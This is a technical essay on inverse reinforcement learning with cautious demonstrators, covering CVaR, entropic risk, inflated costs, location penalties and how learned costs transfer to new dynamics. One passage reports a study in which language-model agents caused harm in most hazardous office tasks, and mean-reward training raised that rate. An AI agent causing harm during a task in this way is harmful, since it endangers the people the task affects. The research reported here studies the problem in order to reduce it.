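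In a simulation with three outcomes and three cost features, Singh and colleagues used 200 demonstrations to recover cost weights close to the true ones. When the costs were known, about 20 sampled states were enough to recover the set of probability weights. The simulated demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly. They also adjusted five continuous controls, and each adjustment gives much more information than a choice between two paths.

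### What a cost function can reproduce

A learner that may use any cost function can fit any demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some Markovian reward. A stationary policy does not change over time, and a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. The construction assigns a cost of 0 to the demonstrator's action in each state and 1 to any other. On the mountain, the safe path then has a cost of 0 and the ledge has a cost of 1.

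A similar construction works for noisy demonstrators. Under maximum causal entropy, a cost of −log π(a|s) reproduces any policy π that gives every action some probability. If someone crosses the ledge once in twenty trips, this formula assigns a cost of about 3.0 to the ledge and 0.05 to the safe path.

Both constructions only rewrite the policy as costs. They prescribe the recorded behavior under any dynamics, so they would keep the walker off the ledge even after somebody installed a railing. A good fit to one policy is weak evidence that the costs are right or that the demonstrator is risk-neutral, because some cost function will always fit. A restricted cost function provides a better test. A risk-neutral learner that could set only a cost per minute could not fit the cautious van driver's behavior, so a good fit to another driver would be better evidence for both claims.

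Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard, under which a reward must rank all policies correctly. Planners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the ranking of the others matters. The 0-or-1 costs fail this standard badly because leaving the safe path has the same cost whether the agent crosses a ledge or a meadow.

Under this standard, a Markovian reward cannot in general express risk aversion. Economists often model risk aversion with a concave utility, in which each further gain adds less. Most people would prefer a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble has the higher average. The equivalent for costs is a function that grows more steeply as the total rises, such as the square of the total. Per-step costs cannot add up to such a function, because two steps with a cost of 1 each add up to 2, while the square of their total is 4.

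Skalse and Abate's theorem makes this precise. Fix the sets of states and actions and a discount factor γ of at least 0.5, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. Let G₁(ξ) and G₂(ξ) be the total discounted rewards of an infinite sequence ξ of state-action pairs under two Markovian reward functions. If

G₁(ξ) ≤ G₁(ξ′) exactly when G₂(ξ) ≤ G₂(ξ′), for all sequences ξ and ξ′,

then there are numbers a and b, with b > 0, such that G₁(ξ) = b·G₂(ξ) + a for every ξ. Such a transformation, called affine, changes the unit and the zero point but not the attitude to risk. No Markovian reward can therefore have a total that is an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of another reward's total, apart from trivial cases.

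The proof describes each sequence by its discounted counts, one for each state-action pair. The total reward is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. The counts are never negative and sum to 1/(1 − γ), so they lie in a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Each corner represents a sequence that repeats one pair forever, and sequences that use only two pairs lie on the edge between those pairs' corners.

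If γ is at least 0.5, these sequences fill the whole edge. At γ = 0.4 they leave a gap, because the count for a given pair is at least 1 in a sequence that starts with that pair and at most 0.67 in a sequence that starts with the other.

The points of the simplex where G₁ has the same value as at the center form a flat slice, which crosses the edges at enough points to fix its position. Real sequences exist at these crossings, and G₁ and G₂ agree on all ties, so G₂ is also constant across the crossings and has the same slice. Two linear functions that share a slice can differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The factor is positive because both functions rank the sequences in the same order.

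The theorem requires agreement on all sequences, even those the dynamics make impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where every path leads to its own end point, a reward can express any transformation of the total. The ledge is such a tree, so a learner could set the cost of each outcome freely and reproduce the cautious valuation exactly. Skalse and Abate object that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would not produce the same behavior in other environments. They do not know whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, but practitioners typically use a γ of at least 0.9. The theorem does not cover CVaR, which is not the expected value of any fixed transformation of the total.

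### Caution that depends on past reward

A simple utility can produce the pattern in Lazzati and Metelli's example, where the choice between a certain 50 euros and a gamble on 150 or nothing depends on how much money the person already has. Suppose that the gamble pays out half the time and that the person values a total of x euros at √x. If they start with nothing, the certain 50 is worth 7.1 and the gamble 6.1. If they start with 1,000 euros, the certain option is worth 32.4 and the gamble 32.8. They therefore prefer the certain 50 in the first case and the gamble in the second, but a cost function defined on the current state and action cannot make both choices strictly best.

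Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy that ignores the past can lose 0.5 units of utility. In their construction, a person first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble on 1. The best policy gambles only after receiving the 1. The constants printed in the proof give a loss of about 0.40, on a utility scale from 0 to 4, because the equation meant to set the loss to 0.5 has no real solution. Adding a step without reward extends the scale to 5 and allows a loss of exactly 0.5, so the proposition still holds. However, the utility in the example flattens and then rises steeply again, so it does not describe a consistently cautious person. The result also gives no estimate of a typical loss.

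They also looked for this dependence in people, by asking 15 lab members about a five-step game with four levels. Staying put paid 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level. A second action paid double but had a one-in-five chance of dropping the player a level, and a third paid nothing but had a one-in-three chance of moving the player up. The participants knew all the rules and said what they would do in 33 combinations of level, step and money collected so far. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the money already collected.

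This is suggestive, but the sample was small, and the participants described their choices instead of playing. The questions also drew attention to the money by varying it while the level and step stayed the same. Any answer that changed by mistake would look like dependence on the past.

The same data show how little one environment can reveal about risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli calculated how far each participant's policy fell short of the best policy under different utilities. The average shortfall was 28% under a risk-neutral utility, 13% under a risk-averse square root and 45% under a risk-seeking square. They take this as support for the square root, but the measure tends to produce that order anyway. A policy that earns half as much as the best with certainty falls short by 50% under the linear utility, 29% under the square root and 75% under the square. Three participants had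 shortfalls of about 1% under all three utilities, so their answers fit risk aversion, risk neutrality and risk seeking equally well.

Planning with an ordinary cost function can account for caution if the state includes the reward collected so far. The agent receives no reward until the end, when it receives the utility of the accumulated total, so an optimal policy needs only the enlarged state. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, but rounding rewards to multiples of ε keeps the number of states at each step to roughly the original number times H/ε. For the four-level game, with rewards scaled to at most 1 and rounded to 0.01, this gives about 2,000 states at each step.

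This reply requires a much larger state in IRL, because the learner does not yet know the rewards and cannot compute the running total. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the learner would have to put the entire history of states and actions into the state. With four states and three actions, there could be as many as 12⁵, or 248,832, five-step histories. A learner with a separate cost for every history could also use the 0-or-1 construction to fit any deterministic policy that depends on the past. Enlarging the state would therefore improve the fit but make it even weaker evidence about the costs.

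Lazzati and Metelli instead assume that the reward is known and learn only the utility. Demonstrations from one environment can still be too little to identify it. In one of their examples, a demonstrator prefers equal chances of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75, and two different utilities explain this choice. If the rejected option is replaced with a 70% chance of 0 and a 30% chance of 1, switching to it is better under one utility and worse under the other.

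## Predicting behavior when hazard probabilities change

Under solutions A, B and C, the walker takes the safe path past the original ledge, but the walker's choices differ between solutions when the chance of a fall changes. The table compares these choices in the training environment and in four new ones. In the first new environment, a guard rail makes falls impossible. In the second, the chance of a fall is half the original. In the third, ice raises it to 0.3, and the safe route is now a long detour that costs 40. In the fourth, the ledge has collapsed, so a fall there is certain, and the only other route costs 150.

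The demonstrator has a true fall cost of 100 and uses CVaR at α = 0.1 throughout. The next three columns show a risk-neutral planner with the learned costs, which are 160 for a fall in A, 1000 for a fall in B, and a location penalty of 4 with no fall cost in C. The last column shows the same planner with the true costs. Every planner uses the new probability p. The numbers in parentheses are valuations of the ledge, and bold marks a choice that differs from the demonstrator's.

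| Environment | p | Safe route | Demonstrator | A | B | C | True costs, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.02 | 8 | safe (25) | safe (8.2) | safe (25) | safe (9) | **ledge (7)** |
| Guard rail | 0 | 8 | ledge (5) | ledge (5) | ledge (5) | **safe (9)** | ledge (5) |
| Lower risk | 0.01 | 8 | safe (15) | **ledge (6.6)** | safe (15) | safe (9) | **ledge (6)** |
| Ice | 0.3 | 40 | safe (105) | safe (53) | safe (305) | **ledge (9)** | **ledge (35)** |
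| Certain drop | 1 | 150 | ledge (105) | **safe (165)** | **safe (1005)** | ledge (9) | ledge (105) |

Subtracting the ledge's true expected cost, 5 + 100p, from each valuation makes the pattern easier to see. For the demonstrator, the remainder is the risk premium, the extra cost that the demonstrator would accept to avoid the uncertainty. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines this premium for rewards and shows that for a risk-averse agent it is zero only when the outcome is certain.

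| p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator's risk premium | 0 | 9 | 18 | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Added by A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 18 | 60 |
| Added by B | 0 | 9 | 18 | 90 | 270 | 900 |
| Added by C | 4 | 3 | 2 | −6 | −26 | −96 |

The premium is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and largest at p = 0.1. An inflated fall cost adds an amount proportional to p, so it adds the most at p = 1, where the premium is zero. Solution C assigns the ledge a cost of 9 at every p, which overestimates the true expected cost when p is below 0.04 and underestimates it when p is higher.

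### Location penalties fail in both directions

Under solution C, the walker crosses the ledge whenever the safe route costs more than 9, regardless of the probability p of a fall. The demonstrator, by contrast, starts crossing when p drops below 0.003 if the safe route costs 8, and stops crossing when p rises above 0.035 if it costs 40. A robot planning with C would therefore avoid a ledge with a guard rail in the first case and walk across an icy one in the second.

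C fails in the ice row only because the ice appears and the safe route gets longer at the same time. If the safe route had become longer without any ice, the demonstrator would have valued the ledge at 25 and crossed it, as C does. If the ice had appeared while the safe route still cost 8, both the demonstrator and C would have stayed off the ledge.

A different penalty would not solve the problem. With no fall cost, the penalty must be at least 3 to explain the training trips and less than 3 to allow a crossing once the rail is up. Keeping the walker off the ice requires a penalty of at least 35, which would also make the walker avoid the railed ledge when the safe route cost 39. The penalty combines the cost of a fall, its old probability and the demonstrator's caution in one number, so the planner cannot replace the old probability with the new one.

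*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about hard constraints. A learner that sees only safe demonstrations can at best recover the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failures themselves, such as hitting a tree. Those states depend on the dynamics of the training environment.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published parallel to solution C. In its example, a direct route through an unsafe state earns 2 and a detour earns 1, and the demonstrator takes the detour. From this, the learner infers a penalty of 1 + β on the unsafe state, where β is a small positive number, which reduces the direct route's value to 1 − β. In a new environment, the direct route earns 2 + β and the detour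 earns 1 − β. The direct route is now worth 1 after the penalty, more than the detour, so the planner takes it.

Another experiment used four grid worlds. Between training and testing, the chance of a random action rose from 0.05 to 0.1, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. During testing, policies based on learned penalties entered forbidden cells, while those based on learned hard constraints came to avoid them. The experiment does not isolate the effect of probability, because the rewards changed too, and its demonstrators obeyed prohibitions instead of weighing risks.

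On the mountain, a hard constraint would help only with the ice. It would also keep the walker off the railed ledge regardless of cost, and force the walker to accept a cost of 150 to avoid a drop that the demonstrator values at 105.

A location penalty ignores probability, which helps in two situations. In one, p is already at least α, so the demonstrator treats the fall as certain and any further increase in p makes no difference. A location penalty of 100 matches the demonstrator's valuation exactly for every p from 0.1 to 1. A learner could find this penalty from trips past a ledge with p = 0.2 if some safe routes cost slightly less than 105 and others slightly more. The penalty would then transfer correctly to more dangerous ledges, but not to one with a guard rail.

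The other case is when the planner does not know the new probability. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated car that can drive 91 steps through a belt of hazardous cells or take a 136-step detour. The chance of a crash is 0.012 in each cell. One planner estimated this chance from earlier observations and then applied a risk-averse rule. It always drove through the belt with 67 observations or fewer, and did so in 73% of runs with 90. It was reliably safe only with 167 or more. At this crash rate, 67 observations include no crashes about 45% of the time, and inflating the fall cost does not change the behavior of a planner that estimates the risk as zero. A sufficiently large location penalty would have kept the car out of the belt from the start.

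### How far an inflated fall cost transfers

Solution A accounts for the probability of a fall, p, but its predictions go wrong just below the training value of 0.02. It sets the ledge's cost at 5 + 160p, so when the safe route costs 8, the planner crosses the ledge if p is below 0.01875. The demonstrator would cross only if p were below 0.003. If p drops from 0.02 to 0.018, the planner takes the ledge, which has a cost of 23 to the demonstrator, to avoid a path that costs 8. With a fall cost of 150, the smallest that explains the training trips, any decrease in p can cause this error.

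For p up to α, solution B matches the demonstrator's valuation of the ledge, 5 + 1000p, so it predicts the demonstrator's choice correctly whatever the safe route costs. Above α, the demonstrator's valuation stays at 105 while B's keeps rising. If the alternative costs 150, B predicts that the demonstrator will avoid the ledge once p exceeds 0.145, but the demonstrator would take it at any probability. B's prediction for the ice row is still correct because the demonstrator's valuation of 105 and B's of 305 are both above 40.

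The disagreement is largest when the fall is certain. Lazzati and Metelli's result about deterministic dynamics, their Proposition 3.2, explains why. They model a demonstrator who maximizes the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward and U is a strictly increasing utility function. If every action has only one possible result, then

argmax_π E[U(G) | π] = argmax_π E[G | π].

Each policy leads to a single path with a known total reward, and a strictly increasing U preserves the order of those totals. The best path is therefore the same for every such U, however risk-averse or risk-seeking.

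The proposition covers expected utility, not CVaR, but the same conclusion follows for CVaR from two of the axioms for coherent risk measures that Singh and colleagues list. Adding a certain amount to a cost adds the same amount to its valuation, and multiplying a cost by a non-negative number multiplies its valuation by that number. The second axiom, with a multiplier of zero, gives a cost of zero a valuation of zero. The first then gives a certain cost of 105 a valuation of 105 at every α. The demonstrator accepts the drop because 105 is less than 150, while A and B add 60 and 900 units for a risk that no longer exists.

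The four new environments do not rule out every risk-neutral explanation, since a fall cost of 120 combined with a location penalty of 2 reproduces all five of the demonstrator's choices in the table. But these values give the ledge an expected cost of 7 + 120p, and no straight line can match the demonstrator's valuation, which climbs to 105 by p = 0.1 and then stays there. If the safe route past the original ledge cost 20, a risk-neutral agent with these values would assign the ledge a cost of 9.4 and cross it, while the demonstrator would still stay off it.

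### When full inflation is enough

Solution B's failures may hardly matter, because most hazards that people take a detour to avoid are rare, and for rare falls B agrees with the demonstrator exactly. A robot that will only meet ledges with fall probabilities between, say, 0.005 and 0.05 does not need to know how the demonstrator feels about falls that are certain. This is a good argument for the ledge, but it depends on several conditions.

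The learner must have seen safe routes with costs on both sides of 25, because otherwise it may return something close to A.

The user also has to know the probability above which B and the demonstrator stop agreeing, which cannot be determined from B. Like B, a demonstrator with a true fall cost of 20 and α = 0.02 values the original ledge at 25, and the two agree at every lower probability. But the demonstrator's valuation stops rising at p = 0.02 instead of 0.1, so it is still 25 on the icy ledge. If the safe route costs 40, the demonstrator would cross the icy ledge, while B predicts the safe route.

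As with the ten ledges in a row, the relevant probability is the chance of an accident on the whole route. For the simulated car, this is about 0.135 over the twelve cells of the belt. For a demonstrator with α = 0.1, B would work with eight such cells but not with nine.

Inflated costs can give wrong predictions even at low probabilities if there is more than one hazard. Suppose the road authority prevents closures for the van driver with α = 0.1, so that those days become clear ones. The snowplough still delays 15% of trips over the pass, so the worst tenth all take 40 minutes, and the driver keeps using the valley road, which takes 35. With the fully inflated costs, about 133 minutes for a trip behind the snowplough and zero for a clear one, the pass has an expected cost of only 0.15 × 133 = 20 minutes, so the planner chooses it. The prediction is wrong because the snowplough's inflation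 factor was correct only while closures made up half of the worst tenth.

The exact agreement also depends on the demonstrator using CVaR. Dong and colleagues instead use an exponential rule, which values costs at (1/b) × log E[exp(b × cost)], where a larger b means more caution. With b = 0.042, a demonstrator who follows this rule values the original ledge at 25 and makes the same choice as the CVaR demonstrator in all five rows of the table. At p = 0.1, however, this demonstrator values the ledge at 53 while B values it at 105, so B is accurate for this demonstrator only near the training probability.

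For a single hazard, full inflation is therefore most useful when the demonstrations cover the range of probabilities the planner will face. A good fit at one low probability does not show that full inflation will work at the others.

### The true costs do not reproduce the demonstrator either

A learner that recovered the true costs but passed them to a risk-neutral planner would still mispredict the demonstrator. The predictions in the last column of the table are wrong in three rows, including the training environment, and right for the guard rail and the certain drop, where the risk premium is zero. With a safe route cost of 8, the planner disagrees with the demonstrator for p between 0.003 and 0.03, the same range in which a risk-neutral learner would have to inflate the fall cost. Predicting every row correctly requires both the fall cost of 100 and the α of 0.1. Singh and colleagues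 give a similar reason for recovering costs and risk attitude separately, since either may change in a new setting while the other stays the same.

Dong and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in language-model agents whose rewards were known. They built 1,295 office and engineering tasks that an agent could finish directly or after checking for a hidden hazard, present in about one in eight episodes. Acting directly had the higher expected reward, but checking had the higher average over the worst quarter of outcomes, so the choice resembled the one at the ledge. Before training, one model, Qwen3-8B, caused harm in 91.6% of hazardous episodes. Training it to maximize mean reward with GRPO, a standard method, raised this rate to 99.7%, while training with a risk-averse objective reduced it to 66.5%. On a second set of tasks, the rate rose from 31.2% to 86.3% with GRPO and fell to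 zero with the risk-averse objective.

They also multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, which amounts to deliberate cost inflation, but most hazardous episodes still ended in a violation. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so beyond a certain point a larger penalty hardly changes the training. The table's planner compares raw expected costs, so it would respond to a larger penalty. Solution B therefore also needs a planner that preserves the size of the costs.

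Theoretical guarantees about transfer cover this problem poorly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from one demonstrator transfers to small changes in the dynamics. For arbitrary changes, it requires at least two demonstrators in sufficiently different dynamics. Villin and colleagues allow for a demonstrator who is not optimal under the learner's model, but their error bound grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. The cautious walker's shortfall grows with the cost of the safe route, so the bound is weakest for the most cautious choices.

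The usual measure of transfer can also hide the error. Villin and colleagues score a learned reward by its policy's largest loss in any environment, measured by the demonstrator's true expected reward plus an entropy term. If we leave out the entropy term, crossing the icy ledge has an expected cost of 35 and the safe route costs 40, so solution C is right to cross and the demonstrator loses 5 by taking the safe route. By the demonstrator's own valuation, however, C loses 65 by crossing.

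## Predicting behavior when noise or dynamics change

Unlike a fall from the ledge, many hazards vary continuously, such as wind that pushes a boat by an unpredictable amount. With such hazards, a learner that fits a cautious demonstrator's behavior in one wind can mispredict the same demonstrator in every other wind, even if it has an exact model of the new wind.

### Steering in random wind

Suppose a helmsman starts at a distance x0 from the center line of a channel and makes one correction u. The wind then adds a random push w, so the boat ends at

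x1 = x0 + u + w.

The push has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². The cost is q·x1² + r·u², where r is the weight on steering effort and q is the weight on ending off center (here a cost weight, not a distorted probability). Its expected value is

q(x0 + u)² + q·s² + r·u².

The wind contributes only the term q·s², which no correction can change. A risk-neutral helmsman therefore chooses u = −k·x0 with

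k = q/(q + r).

The gain k is the share of the initial offset that the correction removes. With q = r = 1, it is 0.5 in any wind. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) explains that it lets an engineer compute the best gain for a noise-free system and use it in a noisy one without loss.

Now suppose that the demonstrator minimizes entropic risk, which is

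(1/θ) × log E[exp(θ × cost)].

This is the exponential rule that Dong and colleagues used, with θ in place of b. A larger θ means more caution. For small θ, entropic risk is roughly the expected cost plus θ/2 times the variance of the cost, and it tends to the expected cost as θ approaches zero.

For a normal push w and any fixed number m, a standard integral gives

E[exp(θq(m + w)²)] = (1 − 2θqs²)^(−1/2) × exp(θqm² / (1 − 2θqs²)),

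provided that 2θqs² is below 1. Setting m = x0 + u, taking the logarithm and dividing by θ turns the demonstrator's objective into

q̃(x0 + u)² + r·u² + a constant, where q̃ = q/(1 − 2θqs²).

The demonstrator therefore steers exactly like a risk-neutral helmsman whose weight on ending off center is q̃ instead of q. The table uses q = r = 1 and θ = 0.5. Its last column is for a risk-neutral learner that observed the demonstrator only at a noise variance of 0.5, with r fixed at 1.

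| Noise variance s² | Effective weight q̃ | Demonstrator's gain | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.952 | 0.667 |

The learner infers q = 2, twice the true value, because no other weight explains the observed gain of 0.667. With this weight, it fits the training data perfectly but steers too hard in calmer conditions and too little in stronger wind. From an offset of 3 in still air, it corrects by 2, while the demonstrator would correct by 1.5. At a variance of 0.8, the demonstrator's correction grows to 2.5 and the learner's is still 2.

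This failure is in one respect worse than the one on the ledge, where a planner could multiply an inflated fall cost by the new probability of falling and get the right answer for rare falls. Here the planner's decision doesn't depend on the noise variance, so no single value of q can match the demonstrator in two winds with different variances.

The demonstrator behaves as if the wind tended to blow away from the center. At a variance of 0.5, the correction from an offset of 3 leaves the boat 1 unit off center. A risk-neutral helmsman would make the same correction if he expected the wind to push the boat 1 unit farther out. At a variance of 0.8, he would have to expect a push of 2 units. These expected pushes grow with the noise and are the continuous version of distorted probabilities.

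Once 2θqs² reaches 1, the expected exponential is infinite whatever the helmsman does, so the rule can no longer rank the corrections. With the table's values, this happens at a variance of 1. Jang describes the condition as a joint limit on noise strength and degree of caution.

### Entropic risk and the scale of costs

Unlike CVaR, entropic risk is not a coherent risk measure because it violates the multiplication axiom (positive homogeneity), as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) explains. At θ = 0.1, an even chance of a cost of 0 or 10 has an entropic risk of 6.2. Doubling the costs to 0 or 20 more than doubles the risk, to 14.3. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists a related measure, entropic value-at-risk, that does satisfy the axioms.

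Rescaling a learned cost function changes the behavior it predicts for a cautious demonstrator if θ stays fixed. Doubling both q and r has no effect on a risk-neutral helmsman, but at θ = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25 it raises the cautious demonstrator's gain from 0.571 to 0.667. Because θ affects behavior only through its products with the cost weights, a learner that normalizes the weights by dividing them by some factor has to multiply θ by the same factor. Singh and colleagues' method for inferring costs and risk attitude together assumes a coherent risk measure, so it does not formally cover this demonstrator.

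### Other cost functions and longer tasks

The learner's error depends on its restriction to quadratic costs. Minimizing entropic risk is the same as minimizing the expected value of exp(θ(q·x1² + r·u²)). A risk-neutral learner allowed any cost function of x1 and u could use this exponential and predict the right gain at every noise level below the limit. However, demonstrations in one wind would not lead it to choose the exponential, because 2·x1² + u² fits them equally well.

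This solution also fails when costs accumulate over several steps, because Skalse and Abate proved that Markovian rewards cannot, in general, represent an exponential of the total cost.

With several steps, a risk-neutral learner may need a spurious cost even to fit the demonstrations in the training wind. Jang gives the full recursion. In the boat example, the weight P on the next position becomes P/(1 − 2θPs²) at each step, and the planner then works backward as usual. Suppose the helmsman makes two corrections, each followed by wind with variance 0.5, and only the final position and the steering effort are costly. The helmsman's gains are 0.5 for the first correction and 0.667 for the second. A risk-neutral learner with q = 2 matches the second gain but predicts 0.4 for the first.

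To match both gains, the learner has to add a cost of one third of the squared offset after the first correction. The demonstrator does not care where the boat is at that point, so this cost resembles a location penalty on the ledge. In still air, the demonstrator's gains would fall to 0.333 and 0.5, while the learner's would stay at 0.5 and 0.667.

### An experiment with a drifting ball

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran a test very close to this example. Six people each steered a virtual ball toward a target line 15 cm away by moving the handle of a robotic arm left or right, which applied a sideways force to the ball. The ball took one second to reach the line, and random forces pushed it sideways on the way.

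Participants received penalty points for the squared distance from the center of the line and for the squared force they used. They saw both penalties on the screen, and the experimenters told them to keep the average total low. Each person did 350 trials, including 50 for practice, in each of four conditions, which combined two noise levels with two penalty rates for force. Without any steering, the average final error would have been five times as large at the higher noise level as at the lower one.

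Linear fits to the last 250 trials in each condition related a person's steering 0.9 seconds into the trial to the ball's position and velocity 150 milliseconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. The fits explained 81% of the variance on average. A risk-neutral controller would have the same gains at both noise levels.

Five of the six participants reacted significantly more strongly to the ball's position at the higher noise level when the penalty on control was low, and four did when it was high. Their reaction to velocity did not change significantly, but simulations of a risk-averse controller had predicted only a modest change there. In the same numbers of participants, control made up a larger share of the total penalty when noise was high, so they were accepting a certain penalty to reduce an uncertain one. Nagengast and colleagues also estimated each person's risk parameter separately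 at the two control-penalty levels, and the estimates were consistent for five of the six.

Nobody fitted an IRL algorithm to these data, but a risk-neutral learner with quadratic costs, fitted to the low-noise trials, would have underestimated how strongly most participants responded in the high-noise trials. A real change in costs cannot explain the difference, because the experimenters set the penalties and kept their form the same.

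A difference between the stated penalties and the ones people felt might explain this behavior. Nagengast and colleagues note that risk sensitivity always depends on the scale used to measure cost. They considered a subjective penalty that levels off for large errors, which earlier work had found in pointing movements, but rejected it because it would encourage risk-seeking. A penalty that grows faster than the square of the error would encourage risk aversion. In the boat example, a risk-neutral helmsman with a cost of x1² + x1⁴/3 + u² would, for small offsets, match the cautious demonstrator's gains of 0.5 in still air and 0.667 at a variance of 0.5. At a variance of 0.8, the helmsman's gain would be 0.722 and the demonstrator's 0.833, but the two would be hard to distinguish in an experiment with only two noise levels.

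The experimenters also used a different mapping from hand position to force at each noise level, so that people would move their hands over a similar range. Someone who had not fully adapted to a new mapping might steer too strongly or too weakly. Nagengast and colleagues compared the first 15 trials of people who had started with different mappings and found no difference, but each group had only three people, and the comparison was possible at only one of the two cost levels. Their simulations give better evidence against sensory noise and reaction delays as an explanation, since including these at realistic levels hardly changed the predictions for a risk-neutral controller.

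They also mention that the same behavior could come from robust control, which guards against a wrong model of the task. This is again the explanation based on unknown odds, and the experiment does not separate it from risk aversion. The sample was small, and risk attitudes vary between situations, so the result is weak evidence of how cautious people are in general. It is much stronger evidence that a cautious person's gain can depend on noise in the way the formula predicts.

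A later study, *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2011), had participants choose between a movement with a fixed effort and one whose effort could turn out lower or higher. The experimenters held the variance fixed and changed the average effort until people chose each option equally often. This measures how people trade average effort against variability more directly than a steering gain does.

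Grau-Moya, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Risk-Sensitivity in Bayesian Sensorimotor Integration*, had people infer a target's position from noisy feedback and made some responses more costly than others. When noise in what they saw made participants more uncertain, they leaned toward the less costly responses. Noise in the ball's path, by contrast, led people to make more effort. Caution can therefore distort a learned cost in different directions, depending on which quantity is uncertain.

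### Noise that enters through the controls

A gain that changes with noise does not prove that the demonstrator is cautious. In many movements, noise grows with the size of the control signal, so that a hard pull on the wheel is less accurate than a gentle one. Suppose the variance of the push is s² + c·u². The expected cost then includes an extra term q·c·u², and the risk-neutral gain becomes

q/(q + r + q·c).

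With q = r = 1, the gain is 0.5 when c = 0 and 0.4 when c = 0.5. A learner that ignored this kind of noise would infer q = 0.667 from the lower gain, underestimating the true weight. This error counteracts cost inflation, so a learner that ignores both effects could infer a plausible cost only because its errors offset each other. Nagengast and colleagues matched the range of hand movements across noise levels partly to keep the effect of this noise out of their results.

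Jang's main theorem describes a case in which extra noise leaves even a cautious demonstrator's gain unchanged. Suppose the wind has a variance of 0.5 and the rudder develops a random shake with a variance of 0.3. If the effort cost depends on the rudder's actual movement, including the shake, the gain stays at 0.667. If the extra 0.3 came from the wind instead, the gain would rise to 0.833.

This is because, after averaging over the wind, the demonstrator's objective is a parabola in the actual rudder movement, with its lowest point at −0.667·x0. A symmetric shake around the intended movement does not shift that point. In this example, the theorem requires the shake's variance to be below one third, and it fails if the cost counts only the intended movement. To predict how a cautious person will respond to more noise, we therefore need to know the noise's total variance, where it enters,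 and which costs it affects.

### Following distance on a wet road

A change in dynamics can be dangerous even when the learner has captured a habit exactly. Suppose two cars are traveling at speed v and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If the follower brakes at the same moment but less sharply, it needs a gap of at least

(v²/2) × (1/a_follower − 1/a_leader)

to avoid a collision, where the a's are the two decelerations. At 20 m/s, with decelerations of 5 and 8 m/s², the leader stops after 25 m and the follower after 40 m, so the gap must be 15 m.

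A careful demonstrator keeps this gap on a dry road, and a learner whose only relevant feature is distance infers a preference for 15 m. On a wet road that halves both decelerations, the stopping distances double to 50 and 80 m, so the required gap becomes 30 m. A planner with the learned preference still keeps 15 m, so if the leader brakes fully, the cars collide after about 4.5 seconds at a closing speed of 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

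The same preference is too cautious at low speeds, because the required gap grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s on a dry road, 3.75 m is enough. Expressing the preferred gap as a time instead of a distance would help only partly. The demonstrator's gap equals 0.75 seconds of travel, which gives 22.5 m at 30 m/s, but the formula requires almost 34 m. These figures ignore reaction time. At 20 m/s, a one-second delay would add 20 m to the gap on both roads, so the learned preference would be 35 m and the wet road would require 50 m, leaving the same 15 m shortfall.

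Qadri and colleagues' result about constraints applies here because 15 m is the distance at which hard braking would make a collision inevitable, and that distance changes with the dynamics. The mistake does not require a cautious demonstrator, since a risk-neutral driver who disliked collisions enough would keep the same gap and mislead the learner in the same way.

Caution matters if the learner instead puts a cost on collisions and recomputes the required gap. Suppose the leader brakes fully on 1% of trips, each meter of gap costs 0.1, and a collision costs 100 regardless of speed. Keeping the required 15 m gap costs 1.5, more than the expected collision cost of 1, so a risk-neutral driver would not keep it. A driver who uses CVaR at α = 0.1 weights the collision at ten times its probability, which raises its cost to 10, and so keeps the gap.

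A learner could explain this with a collision cost of 160, which makes the expected cost 1.6. On the wet road, the required gap costs 3, so the planner gives up the gap altogether. With a fully inflated collision cost of 1000, it would keep 30 m, as the demonstrator would. A collision cost can therefore predict behavior under new dynamics where a distance preference cannot, but only if the demonstrations included gaps costly enough to show how much cost the demonstrator would accept.

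### Theorems about transfer

Theorists have studied more generally when a learned reward remains useful in new dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyzed how wrong the reward can be when the demonstrator does not follow the rule the learner assumes. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both produce the same ranking of all policies.

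For learners based on the Boltzmann model or maximum causal entropy, they found that the error stays within a given bound if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the assumed model would under some reward within that distance of the true one. The cautious helmsman fits this description in any single wind, behaving exactly like a risk-neutral helmsman with q̃ in place of q. The learner's error is then exactly the inflation of q to q̃. In another wind, the same helmsman corresponds to a different altered reward.

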